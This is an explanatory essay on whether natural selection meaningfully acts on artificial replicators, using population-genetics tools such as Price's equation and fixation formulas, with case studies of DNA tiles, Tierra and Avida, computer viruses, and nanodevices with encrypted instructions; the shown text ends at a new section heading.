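# Does Natural Selection Act on Self-Replicating Nanodevices, Corporations and AI Models?

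## What natural selection needs, and how to estimate its strength

Natural selection is the process by which inherited features that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals, but the argument isn't limited to living things. Writers on technology have applied it to machines that build copies of themselves, to companies, and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some hold that anything that competes and copies itself must evolve. Others reply that one can estimate the strength of selection, and that it is close to zero in several of these cases.

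Both positions appear in a January 2004 exchange on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other far-off technology. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) compared the hope of ending Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". He held that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, answered that he would expect a noticeable amount of selection only with frequent death to free up resources, substantial variation in characteristics and in reproduction, a correlation between the two, and many generations. Metzger disputed nearly all of these conditions. He wrote that single-celled organisms with no fixed life span still evolve, that a little variation is enough to start with because slight advantages compound, and that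 animal breeders have produced astounding changes in six to twelve generations.

Some of these replies are right, but how much they matter depends on numbers that neither man gave. Three years later, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) returned to Metzger's claim and argued that companies face very little selection pressure, as do nanodevices (machines built to atomic precision) with well-protected instructions. Later sections test Yudkowsky's conclusion case by case, using tools from population genetics that work for any replicator.

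Here, a replicator is anything whose features pass to copies of it, whether it makes the copies itself or something else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator from an "interactor", the whole on which the environment acts directly. For example, a gene is a replicator, and the animal that carries it is an interactor. Heritable variation means differences between replicators that pass to their copies.

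The mutation rate is the chance of a heritable copying error, and it is meaningful only with its unit. Yudkowsky puts it at 10⁻⁸ per DNA base per generation, which gives one altered copy in 100,000 for a gene of 1,000 bases and about thirty errors per copy for a genome of three billion bases. The last term is the fitness advantage, s, the fraction by which a variant out-reproduces the rest. If s = 0.03, carriers of the variant leave 103 offspring for every 100 that the others leave.

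### Variation, fitness and heredity

The usual summary of what natural selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change.

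Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so genes, culture or anything else could supply the correlation. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. This example shows that Metzger's premise of limited resources is unnecessary, and it counts equally against Yudkowsky's 2004 requirement of frequent death.

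Selection of this bare kind can be very strong. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. When they added a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. The mutant therefore doubled about twice while the original doubled once, so s was roughly 1 per generation of the original.

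The three principles are only a minimum, though, and a population can meet all of them without changing. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith collected cases where this happens. One example, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) takes from Robert Brandon, has twelve individuals who differ in wealth: four have 2 units, four have 1.67 and four have 1.33. Two of the richest leave two offspring each, two of the poorest leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Wealth is heritable, and a plot of offspring wealth against parental wealth has a slope of 0.74. But some offspring are a step poorer than their parents, so the next generation again has four individuals at each level.

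In another of his cases, tall individuals have more and taller offspring on average, but average height does not change. This is because the tall individual who has many offspring is not one of those whose offspring are reliably tall.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that verbal recipes like these are useful approximations that hold most of the time. But they are yes-or-no conditions, so they don't measure how strong selection is. A population in which one variant has an advantage of one part in a billion meets them just as well as Spiegelman's RNA did. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make the related point about AI that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions.

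### Price's equation

George Price published a formula in the early 1970s that replaces the yes or no with an amount. Take any feature one can measure and call its value z. Let w be relative fitness, meaning the number of offspring a replicator leaves divided by the population's average. Let Δz be the gap between the average value among a replicator's offspring and the replicator's own value. Then, over one generation,

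change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Cov, the covariance of fitness and z, measures the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when high fitness tends to go with high values of z, and it grows with the spread of both. The second term, called the transmission term, is the average of Δz over all the parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. It covers everything else that makes offspring differ from parents, such as copying errors biased in one direction or better food.

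Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes q for each type's share of the parents, z for its average trait value, q′ for the share of the offspring that descend from that type, and z′ for the average trait value among those offspring. The change in the population's average is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits this change into a selection term, Σ(q′ − q)z, and a transmission term, Σq′(z′ − z). The derivation uses no biological assumptions, so the equation holds for anything with parents and offspring.

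Suppose half the members of a population have z = 10 and leave two copies each, and the other half have z = 12 and leave three. The average of z is 11, average fitness is 2.5 copies, and the relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 + 1.2 × 12) − 11 = 0.2. If copying is exact, the other term is zero and the average rises from 11 to 11.2.

If the better type's copies average 11.5 instead of 12, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The average then falls to 10.9, even though selection favours high values as strongly as before. Brandon's puzzle about wealth has the same solution. Selection raises the average by 0.11 in each generation, and biased inheritance lowers it by the same amount.

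Yudkowsky uses the equation with only the covariance term and mentions the second term as a correction for features that are not straightforwardly heritable. Leaving out this correction is mostly harmless for DNA, but it may be larger than the covariance term for a company that founds another company or a machine that builds machines.

He draws two lessons from the covariance term. Since w is relative fitness, a gene that saved its entire species from extinction would not become any more common through doing so, because carriers and non-carriers would benefit alike. His other lesson concerns correlation, which people easily confuse with covariance. (Yudkowsky calls correlation covariance divided by variance, which is loose; the divisor is the product of the two standard deviations.) Turned round, the definition reads

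Cov(w, z) = correlation × spread of w × spread of z,

where "spread" is the standard deviation. A perfect correlation therefore guarantees nothing if either spread is tiny.

In his illustration, one quantity runs from 0 to 9 and another only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. Suppose the first is z, with ten equally common values, and the second is the number of offspring, which rises linearly with z. The correlation is exactly 1, but the covariance between z and relative fitness is only about 0.000015. The average of z therefore rises from 4.5 by that amount per generation, and takes about 68,000 generations to rise by one unit. If offspring numbers ran from 50 to 59 instead, the correlation would still be 1, but the average would rise by 0.15 per generation, about ten thousand times as fast.

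The equation describes only one step of change. Applying it to the next generation requires the new fitnesses and the new spread, which it does not supply. Critics such as Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have called it a tautology for reasons like this. Frank, who believes he used the word first, accepts it and sees no harm in it. He regards the equation as an exact way of dividing up a change, and says that predictions over many generations need further assumptions. The standard assumptions of population genetics lead to two short formulas.

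### How likely a variant is to spread, and how long it takes

Fixation is the spread of a variant until every member of the population carries it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the textbook approximations for a single new mutant:

chance of fixation ≈ 2s

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population and ln the natural logarithm. A 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, gives a 6% chance of fixation. In a population of 100,000 the spread then takes 768 generations.

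The first figure means that a clearly beneficial mutation usually disappears, through bad luck while it is still rare. R. A. Fisher worked this out in the 1920s, and *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* retraces his method. While a mutation is rare, one can follow its carriers alone, each of whom leaves a random number of offspring with an average of 1 + s. Because that average is so close to 1, most family lines die out within a few generations. A line that reaches a substantial share of the population is almost certain to go on to fixation.

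*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that a beneficial mutant's chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, where s is the mutant's selective advantage. The rule assumes a small s, a large population of constant size, and one initial mutant. In the standard model the variance is about 1, so the chance is about 2s.

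Each of these assumptions can fail for artificial replicators. A reader in LessWrong's rerun thread for *Evolutions Are Stupid* noticed that a mutant with ten times the normal number of children has s = 9, so the formula gives it an impossible 1,800% chance of fixation. Motoo Kimura's fuller formula, described on the web page *fixation of new alleles*, avoids this. For one mutant in a population that reproduces asexually, the chance is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). In a large population, that gives 5.8% for s = 0.03 and practically 100% for s = 9.

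When N is small, luck affects which variant takes over far more than a small advantage does. Among ten replicators, a variant with a 3% advantage has a 13% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage.

Reliable machines differ from the textbook case in the other direction. If every replicator leaves almost exactly the same number of copies, the variance is far below 1 and a beneficial variant rarely dies out by chance. If no replicators die, it cannot die out. Applying the 6% from animals to well-made machines would therefore underestimate selection.

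The formula for time assumes that the ratio of carriers to non-carriers increases by a factor of 1 + s each generation. To go from one carrier among N to one non-carrier among N, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about N², which takes ln(N²) / ln(1 + s) generations, or roughly 2 ln(N) / s. The formula also assumes that s and N stay constant and that the variant is one of those that succeed.

It is a slightly rough average. Charlesworth (2019) points out in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* that smooth growth poorly describes a variant's spread when the variant is very rare or nearly universal, and that actual times can vary considerably even in very large populations. Roberts and Josephs (2026) add in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* that changes in population size complicate the relation.

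Halving s doubles the time, but population size has little influence because it is inside the logarithm. Yudkowsky's figure for 500,000 individuals is 875 generations, 107 more than for 100,000. Starting with more copies also shortens the time only modestly. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy*, a study of a mutation in blood cells, gives the time for a variant with i initial copies as (2 ln N − ln i) / s. A variant that begins with 100 copies among 100,000 needs 614 generations, compared with 768 if it begins with one.

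Metzger is right that slight advantages compound like interest. After n generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has grown by a factor of (1 + s)ⁿ, which is close to e^(sn) for small s, so the result depends on the product of s and n. With s = 0.03, ten generations multiply the ratio by 1.34 and 768 generations multiply it by several billion. With s = 10⁻⁸, a million generations multiply it by 1.01.

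His example of animal breeding follows the same arithmetic. A breeder who lets only a tenth of the animals reproduce gives the chosen ones ten times the average fitness, and works with variation that the population already contains, so a dozen generations can change the animals a lot. This is breeder selection, in which people decide which variants to copy. In uncontrolled selection, variants spread by their own success at getting copied. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology. The same equations do apply to both, but the values of s usually differ.

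### What complex adaptation needs in addition

The discussion so far has assumed that the variant already exists. In practice it has to arise first, and waiting for it can take longer than its spread. In Yudkowsky's example, a population of a million with 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation produces a particular mutation about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of fixation, the first one that goes on to fix arises after about 1,700 generations on average. It then takes about 920 more generations to spread.

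An organ or mechanism with many parts needs many mutations to spread through the population, mostly one after another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that already have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so B is unlikely to spread until A is common. A third mutation, which improves A in the presence of B, is then unlikely to spread until B is common. Each mutation takes around a thousand generations to spread, so complex adaptations evolve slowly even with DNA.

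This is the background to the list with which Yudkowsky ends *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He names seven conditions which, if they all hold, yield enough selection to produce complex adaptations:

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. So do their rates of reproduction.
4. The correlation between characteristics and reproduction persists.
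5. Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately, and the inheritance lasts over many generations.
6. New births frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of the above continues through many iterations.

The summary of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* reproduced in LessWrong's rerun thread adds a continuing source of new variation to the requirements. This is sensible because selection uses up variation. Once a variant is fixed, meaning every member of the population has it, there is no variation left at that spot for selection to act on.

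Yudkowsky's 2007 claim is narrower than the one in his 2004 email. The email presented a similar list as requirements for any noticeable selection pressure, and Metzger's objections and Lewontin's bacteria example are good arguments against that version. The 2007 list concerns complex adaptation, where many successive generations and accurate inheritance are much harder to do without. It is not a list of conditions for selection to have any effect, or to do harm.

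Yudkowsky remarks that if great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate over no more than four generations. This limit can be calculated. Suppose that offspring keep a fraction h of their parents' departure from some fixed baseline, and that selection shifts the average by S in each generation. The average departure grows at first, then levels off at hS / (1 − h), where the loss in transmission cancels the gain from selection. That maximum is S, one generation's shift, when h = 0.5, but 9S when h = 0.9 and 99S when h = 0.99. At DNA's error rate, a gene of 1,000 bases is copied about 100,000 times before it changes.

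Accurate copying thus lets the effects of selection accumulate, but it also cuts off the supply of new variants, and engineers can make copying much more accurate than biology has. Two common tools for this are checksums and error-correcting codes. A checksum is a short number computed from data and stored with them. If a machine recomputes the number from a copy and gets a different result, the copy has changed and the machine can discard it, although an altered copy will occasionally give the right number. An error-correcting code adds redundant data that a machine can use to restore a damaged copy exactly, but with too much damage it may fail or restore the wrong data. With either tool, the rate that matters for evolution is the rate of errors that get past the check, which can be many orders of magnitude lower than the rate at which errors occur.

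### Stars that burn longer

Much of the talk about evolving companies and machines relies on selection only in a weak sense. Yudkowsky gives the example of stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be there when we look, so the stars we see last longer on average than a random sample of all the stars that ever formed. But a star that burns for an unusually long time does not pass this trait on to other stars, so astronomers don't expect generations of stars to have built up intricate internal machinery for staying alight.

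A commenter on the essay objected that stars do leave something behind, since heavy elements from dying stars end up in later ones. They do, but the material mixes with the surrounding gas, so a new star does not inherit its traits from any one old star. The stars that burn longest have also returned the least material so far.

The stars undergo one-step selection, a single round of sorting among existing variants. Godfrey-Smith calls the same process among organisms culling. If one type dies of a disease more often than another and nobody reproduces, the proportions of the two types change, but he would not call that by itself evolution by natural selection. In cumulative selection, the survivors reproduce, their offspring inherit the traits that made them survive, new variants arise among the offspring, and the sorting repeats.

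A round of sorting that keeps one variant in a thousand can settle about ten yes-or-no features, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A single round of sorting random variants, however harsh, will not produce a design that needs hundreds of such features to be right at once. If something has a complicated feature after only a few rounds, the complexity must have come from elsewhere, usually a human designer. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to companies.

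One-step selection can still matter a great deal, because a rare variant that already exists may be dangerous without further improvement. Whether it becomes common depends on s and n, so an inability to evolve complex adaptations gives no protection against it.

### Four quantities to estimate

For any particular replicator, the question of how much selection there is comes down to four estimates.

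- The supply of heritable variants. This is the number of copies made per generation times the mutation rate per copy, after any error checks, plus whatever variants people introduce deliberately. Only a part of them will be beneficial. In a large population of constant size, a fraction of about 2s of those will escape early extinction.
- Their effect on reproduction, which is s. A feature may matter a great deal to a machine's owner and have an s of zero.
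- The persistence of inheritance, meaning the number of copyings that a feature survives before errors, redesign or a change of management wipe it out.
- The number of generations. Yudkowsky counts these by the fraction of the population that is newly made, so that if a tenth of it is replaced each year, a generation takes ten years. Growth without deaths gives few of them: forty doublings turn one replicator into a trillion, and over forty generations a 3% advantage only triples a variant's share.

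A low value for one of these can cancel high values for the others. For example, if a feature gives an advantage of 0.1% and lasts for fifty copyings on average, selection can raise the share of replicators with that feature by at most about 5% over what it would otherwise have been, whether the population replicates for a thousand generations or a million.

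## Artificial replicators that do evolve: DNA tiles, self-copying programs and computer viruses

Experimenters have built several replicators that show selection can act on things that are not alive in any ordinary sense. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could construct a copy of itself. He wanted such machines to become more complex over time, so he required "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations". This excluded growing crystals, which reproduce only in a trivial sense.

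His machine uses a coded description of itself in two ways. It follows the description to build a new machine, and it copies the description, without interpreting it, for the new machine to use. Taylor explains in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that an error in a part of the description not needed for reproduction will then appear in the offspring, which can still reproduce and pass the error on.

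Copying and mutation alone may not keep a population evolving. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran the first computer experiments on artificial evolution in 1953. In an earlier version on graph paper, numbers copied themselves along a row of squares, and a different number appeared wherever two of them collided. The population adapted to its conditions and then stopped changing. Barricelli complained that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Taylor would call this limited heredity, where only a few forms can reproduce themselves, rather than indefinite heredity, where there is no practical limit to the number of such forms.

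### DNA tiles

Zhou, Sha and colleagues (2021), in *Mutations in artificial self-replicating tiles*, made replicators out of folded DNA. The DNA is building material and carries no genes. Each replicator is a pair of cross-shaped tiles, A joined to B, in a solution that also contains single A and B tiles. When the solution cools to 22 °C, short sticky strands on a pair hold a single A and a single B side by side. Ultraviolet light bonds these two permanently. Heating to 48 °C then releases the new pair, which can serve as a template in the next cycle. Single tiles rarely join without a template.

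The same laboratory had already shown selection without mutation. According to Chemistry World, one type of pair multiplied faster in acid and another at neutral pH, but neither type produced the other. To make mutation possible, Zhou and colleagues designed a second pair, CD, whose sticky strands match those of AB at all but three of 42 bases.

A C tile then bound in A's place 16% of the time, and a D tile bound in B's place equally often. The chemistry prevents A from bonding with D, or C with B, so a mutant pair forms only when both errors occur together. Mutant pairs therefore make up 0.16² / (0.16² + 0.84²), or about 3.5%, of new pairs.

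In the first experiment, the two species multiplied at nearly the same rate, AB by a factor of 3.7 per cycle and CD by 3.9. The researchers started with only AB pairs, and over 15 cycles the share of CD rose towards a half. Mutation alone can explain this, because two species that multiply equally fast and mutate into each other at the same rate end up equally common. In Price's equation, the change would belong to the transmission term.

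In the second experiment, the researchers altered AB so that it could at most double per cycle, while CD could roughly quadruple. CD caught up with AB within five cycles, became dominant and levelled off after nine. Over 13 cycles, the growth of the whole mixture rose from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold per cycle. This is very strong selection, since quadrupling instead of doubling gives a selection coefficient (s) of 1.

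A rough calculation with these rates and 3.5% mutation in each direction gives equal numbers of AB and CD after about six cycles and a final CD share of about 95%. CD cannot reach 100% because some of its offspring mutate back to AB.

With selection this strong, the high mutation rate saves time but is not essential. Each tube started with more than a billion AB pairs, so the first cycle produced tens of millions of mutants. A single CD pair among a billion AB pairs would have needed about thirty cycles to catch up with AB, provided it survived the first few.

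However, these tiles have limited heredity. The researchers designed both species and supplied all four kinds of tile from the start, so selection could only change the proportions of two known forms. They suggest adding more species (E, F, G and so on), but people would have to design each one. Mutation is also hard to arrange in such systems. Bissette (2021), in *Controlled mutation rates in synthetic replicators*, notes that chemists have struggled to achieve it in replicators built from synthetic chain molecules.

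### Tierra and Avida

A computer copies a program exactly unless a fault occurs or a programmer deliberately adds errors. The biologist Thomas Ray added them in Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. He started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000 (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*).

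The program searches for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end and subtracts their positions to find its length. It then requests a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction starts the copy running as a separate program. Once about 375 programs have filled the memory to 80%, the system begins deleting programs to make room, starting mostly with the oldest and those that have made the most errors.

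Ray set the system to flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which puts an error in roughly 3–8% of copies of an 80-instruction program. It also flipped one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and instructions occasionally gave slightly wrong results. He writes that without mutations at the outset, a run would show no evolution.

The first important novelty was a parasite. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They can still reproduce, because Tierra prevents programs from overwriting each other but not from running each other's code. When a 45-instruction program searches for a copying routine, it uses a neighbour's.

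Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, or after around ten generations. Mutations in Ray's experiment were frequent enough to explain this speed. One generation of 375 programs takes about 300,000 executed instructions, and by a rough calculation, any particular bit flips in one of the programs every nine to fifteen generations.

The parasites' advantage was large, but it depended on how common they were. If every program gets equal processor time, copying 45 instructions instead of 80 could give an s of up to about 0.8. Once parasites outnumber hosts, many parasites find no copying routine nearby and fail to reproduce. Parasite and host numbers therefore rose and fell in cycles, and the formulas for fixation do not apply because they assume a constant s.

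Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions then got around it. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, the routine changed the settings of the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the exploiting program. This drove the parasites to extinction. The programs that took over next were 24% shorter than the ancestor but could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and 27-instruction cheats invaded these groups. This was cumulative selection, since each new type exploited or resisted features that earlier selection had made common.

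Parasites are a common problem for replicators. *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* reports that DNA replicating inside artificial compartments gained advantageous mutations within ten rounds. In an undivided solution, however, the replicators died out, probably because parasites took over. Replicators also commonly shrink. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* explains that the RNA in Sol Spiegelman's experiments became shorter because shorter molecules replicated faster.

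In some long Tierra runs, programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. At that rate, a program of 1,000 instructions would have about 0.4 to 1 errors each time it was copied. Two of these populations died out, and Ray suspects that hardly any of their programs could still reproduce accurately.

He also found that setting the mutation rate to zero did not always stop evolution. Parasites copied sloppily and mixed pieces of different programs, which created new variants without any flipped bits. To stop evolution completely, he also had to require offspring to be identical to their parents.

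Avida, a later system of the same kind, tested more clearly whether selection can build something complicated. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only replicate. The copying error rate was 0.0025 per instruction. With occasional insertions and deletions included, each copy had an average of 0.225 mutations, so about 80% of first-generation copies were exact.

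Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations. The reward for the simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the reward for the hardest, EQU, increased it 32-fold. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks where they agree. Unless the new ability slows replication, even the smallest reward corresponds to a selection coefficient (s) of about 1, compared with 0.03 for a large beneficial mutation in an animal.

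After almost 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In the population examined most closely, the first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Reaching that program took 111 mutational steps. The second-to-last step more than halved the program's fitness, but without it the last step would not have produced EQU.

When the researchers rewarded EQU but not the simpler operations, none of the 50 populations evolved it. These populations produced more programs than those also rewarded for simpler operations, an average of about 21 million each against 12 million. Large rewards, plenty of mutation and thousands of generations were not enough without useful intermediate stages that selection could preserve.

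Both systems use a programming language that their designers made tolerant of errors. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv point out in *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms* that one flipped bit can crash a program on a real processor. In Tierra, an instruction that cannot work at worst does nothing. In their own system, Physis, programs evolved over a few thousand generations to replicate in about half the original time. Tierra, Avida and Physis show that programs can evolve by natural selection, but their designers supplied the errors, the tolerance for errors and the constant replacement of old programs.

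### What happens when space runs out

Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a system that mutated often but hardly adapted. Each cell of a grid can hold its own tiny neural network, which sets the cell's state based on the states of its neighbours. An empty cell next to a living one can receive a copy of that neighbour's network. The network's behaviour is determined by 40 numbers, called weights, and each has a 2% chance of changing in the copy, so about 55% of copies differ from the original.

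In most of the long runs, cells died after four or eight generations, and new copies took their place. Without this age limit, the grid filled up. Few cells then died, few new networks formed, and the number of different networks rose at first but later fell.

This result helps to settle the disagreement between Metzger and Yudkowsky about death. Selection needs no deaths while there is room to grow, as Lewontin's bacteria showed. Once a fixed space is full, though, there can be no further generations unless something is removed to make room for new copies. Tierra deletes programs, a new program in Avida overwrites an existing one, and Zhou and colleagues carried only a third of each batch of DNA tiles over to the next cycle.

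Too much turnover can also cause extinction. Four of the 24 long configurations died out within a few dozen generations. In all four, cells lived for only four generations and had a 50% chance per generation of replacing their network with a mutated copy of a neighbour's, so a working network rarely lasted long enough to spread.

Jain and colleagues do not claim adaptation, even in the populations that survived. A network must keep its cell alive, but selection does not otherwise favor one network over another. The viable variants therefore drift apart at random, with s close to zero.

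### Computer viruses and worms

Self-copying programs have also spread outside the laboratory. A computer virus attaches copies of itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads between machines on its own. Both have existed in very large numbers for decades, and antivirus software constantly removes them. If copying and competition were enough for evolution, we would expect these programs to have evolved.

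Ray wrote in 1991 that computer viruses replicate but do not evolve. Twenty years later, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) argued in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that evolving viruses are possible, but conceded that they knew of none that had evolved new functions over successive generations, apart from a hint and some failed attempts. Attackers had created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the three researchers knew, people had engineered all the new viruses.

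One obstacle to the evolution of computer viruses is that ordinary computers copy them accurately. Another is that ordinary machine code rarely survives a random change. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that several to tens of percent of mutations leave a working program in systems such as Avida, while the code of common PC processors tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its content. They cite research suggesting that evolution works best when 10–40% of mutations do no harm, because a lineage can then accumulate changes until a useful combination appears.

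Many computer viruses vary from copy to copy, but this variation hardly helps them evolve. Polymorphic viruses change the appearance of their code each time they copy themselves, to escape antivirus programs that search for known sequences, but their behaviour stays the same. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and argue that it produces no differences in fitness, since a scanner that recognises a virus by its behaviour catches every version equally.

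This claim is overstated. When a scanner recognises only some appearances, copies that look different do survive more often. But the survivors' offspring change their appearance again, so they do not inherit the version that escaped. In the earlier formula for accumulated selection, hS / (1 − h), the inherited fraction h is close to zero, and so is the gain that can build up. The virus does pass on its ability to vary, but every copy already has that ability.

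Computer viruses have occasionally mutated by accident. In one case, random damage changed a nonessential part of a Windows virus. The virus could still copy itself, and most scanners missed the new variant. In another case, a fault in Microsoft Word corrupted viruses written in Word's built-in programming language and created thousands of variants. That language tolerated errors better than machine code, so damaged copies could easily survive.

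A virus variant that scanners miss meets Lewontin's three conditions, and its selection coefficient s may be large. It could spread without further improvement. But Iliopoulos and colleagues give no example of a second useful accidental change that built on the first, which cumulative selection would require.

They don't believe that lack of time is the obstacle. A laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the complex new ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they estimate that a computer virus could go through that many within weeks. A virus can copy itself that fast, but if it doubles its number of infected machines each generation, it reaches a billion machines in thirty generations. To continue for thousands more, it needs machines that lose the infection and catch it again, or a steady supply of new ones.

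Malicious software has nevertheless changed enormously. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of its history to ecological succession, in which one community of plants replaces another. He attributes the changes to new computing environments, competition between malicious programs and the contest with antivirus software. The comparison is apt because succession does not require evolution. Oaks can replace birches in a forest without having evolved from them. Selection among viruses helped determine which ones remained common, while programmers supplied the new designs.

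### Comparing the four quantities

The table uses the case in which CD tiles had the advantage. For Tierra and Avida, it gives the average number of times a single instruction is copied before a copying error changes it. The virus estimates cover only viruses that people wrote before AI systems could rewrite code.

| | DNA tiles | Tierra and Avida | Computer viruses and worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of heritable variants | 3.5% of new pairs, but only one alternative form | Copying errors in 3–8% of Tierra's first copies; mutations in about 20% of Avida's | Very few useful copying errors; hundreds of thousands of new programs a year from people |
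| Effect on reproduction (s) | About 1 per cycle | Often zero or negative; 1 or more for some new abilities | Usually zero or negative for random changes; possibly large for a variant that scanners miss |
| Persistence of inheritance | About 29 copyings | About 400 copyings in Avida, 1,000–2,500 in Tierra | Very long for function; often a single copying for the appearance of polymorphic code |
| Number of generations | 13 | Thousands | About 30 to fill a billion machines by doubling; more only with turnover |

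The first row of the table shows the largest difference between computer viruses and the evolving programs. Viruses inherit their functions more accurately than any program in Tierra or Avida, so almost all their useful new features have had to come from programmers.

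## Nanodevices built from checked digital instructions

Computer viruses hardly evolve, partly because computers happen to copy them so accurately. Some engineers want to design self-copying machines that cannot evolve at all. These machines, called assemblers, would be no bigger than bacteria and would follow instructions to put atoms or small molecules in place one at a time. Among other things, an assembler could build another assembler. Nobody has made one, so all figures for it are estimates or illustrations.

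*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a minimal version that the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1992. It would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fit into a cube 100 nanometres across. A self-contained assembler would also need a computer and a memory. As in von Neumann's design, it would follow its instructions to build the body of a new machine, then copy the instructions into the new machine's memory. A mistake in copying the instructions is a mutation that later generations inherit, whereas a mistake in building usually spoils only one machine.

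In *Evolution and nanotech*, a post to the Usenet group sci.nanotech, Ian (1992) imagined a tank of nanomachines that make telephones and also reproduce to replace broken machines. He reasoned that cosmic rays would sometimes alter a machine's program, that evolution needs only self-replication and mutation, and that a mutant that reproduced without making telephones would soon fill the tank. The group's moderator replied that engineers can build machines with or without the ability to evolve, and that building ones that evolve would be "antisocial".

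### Encrypted instructions

A year and a half earlier, in *Re: Is this stuff for real?*, Chris Phoenix (1991) had described a machine that could not mutate to the same group. A new copy cannot switch itself on. It sends the contents of its memory back to its parent, which switches it on only if the program is correct. Phoenix guessed that this check could make it unlikely that any nanomachine would ever have an undetected memory error, and asked readers who knew information theory to check his guess.

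In *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, Tom Schneider (1991) replied with another idea, which a reader named Mike Higgins had credited to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle: "Encrypt the genes of your nanomachine replicators." Schneider liked the idea and cited Claude Shannon's theorem that one can make transmission errors as rare as one wishes. But that theorem concerns error-correcting codes, which repair a damaged message, whereas encryption turns slight damage into total damage.

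Merkle's idea became a formal recommendation after a workshop that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, helped organise in Monterey, California, in February 1999. In the institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, the participants recommended that any device carrying a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it, so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". They also wanted developers to discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories, and to build in termination dates or a dependence on a substance that does not occur in nature.

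Encryption is useful here for a side effect rather than for secrecy. A good cipher mixes data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the encrypted text changes about half the bits that come out of the decoder. The device would copy the encrypted text without decrypting it, and decrypt it only to build something. If a cosmic ray flips one bit of the stored text, the decoder produces noise, which no machine can use to build a working copy of itself.

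Not every cipher has this effect on a whole file. Some combine the data with a secret stream of bits, one bit at a time, so a flipped bit in the encrypted text flips just one bit of the instructions. Others work on short blocks, and a flipped bit leaves most of the other blocks readable. To follow the Foresight recommendation, engineers would have to choose a method that mixes the entire set of instructions together.

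In DNA or in Tierra, a mutant is nearly the same as its parent and has a fair chance of working. With encrypted instructions, a mutant would instead be a random draw from all possible sets of instructions. If a working replicator needs just 300 particular bits to be right, a random draw succeeds about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so selection would have no slightly different replicators to act on.

### Devices that hold no instructions

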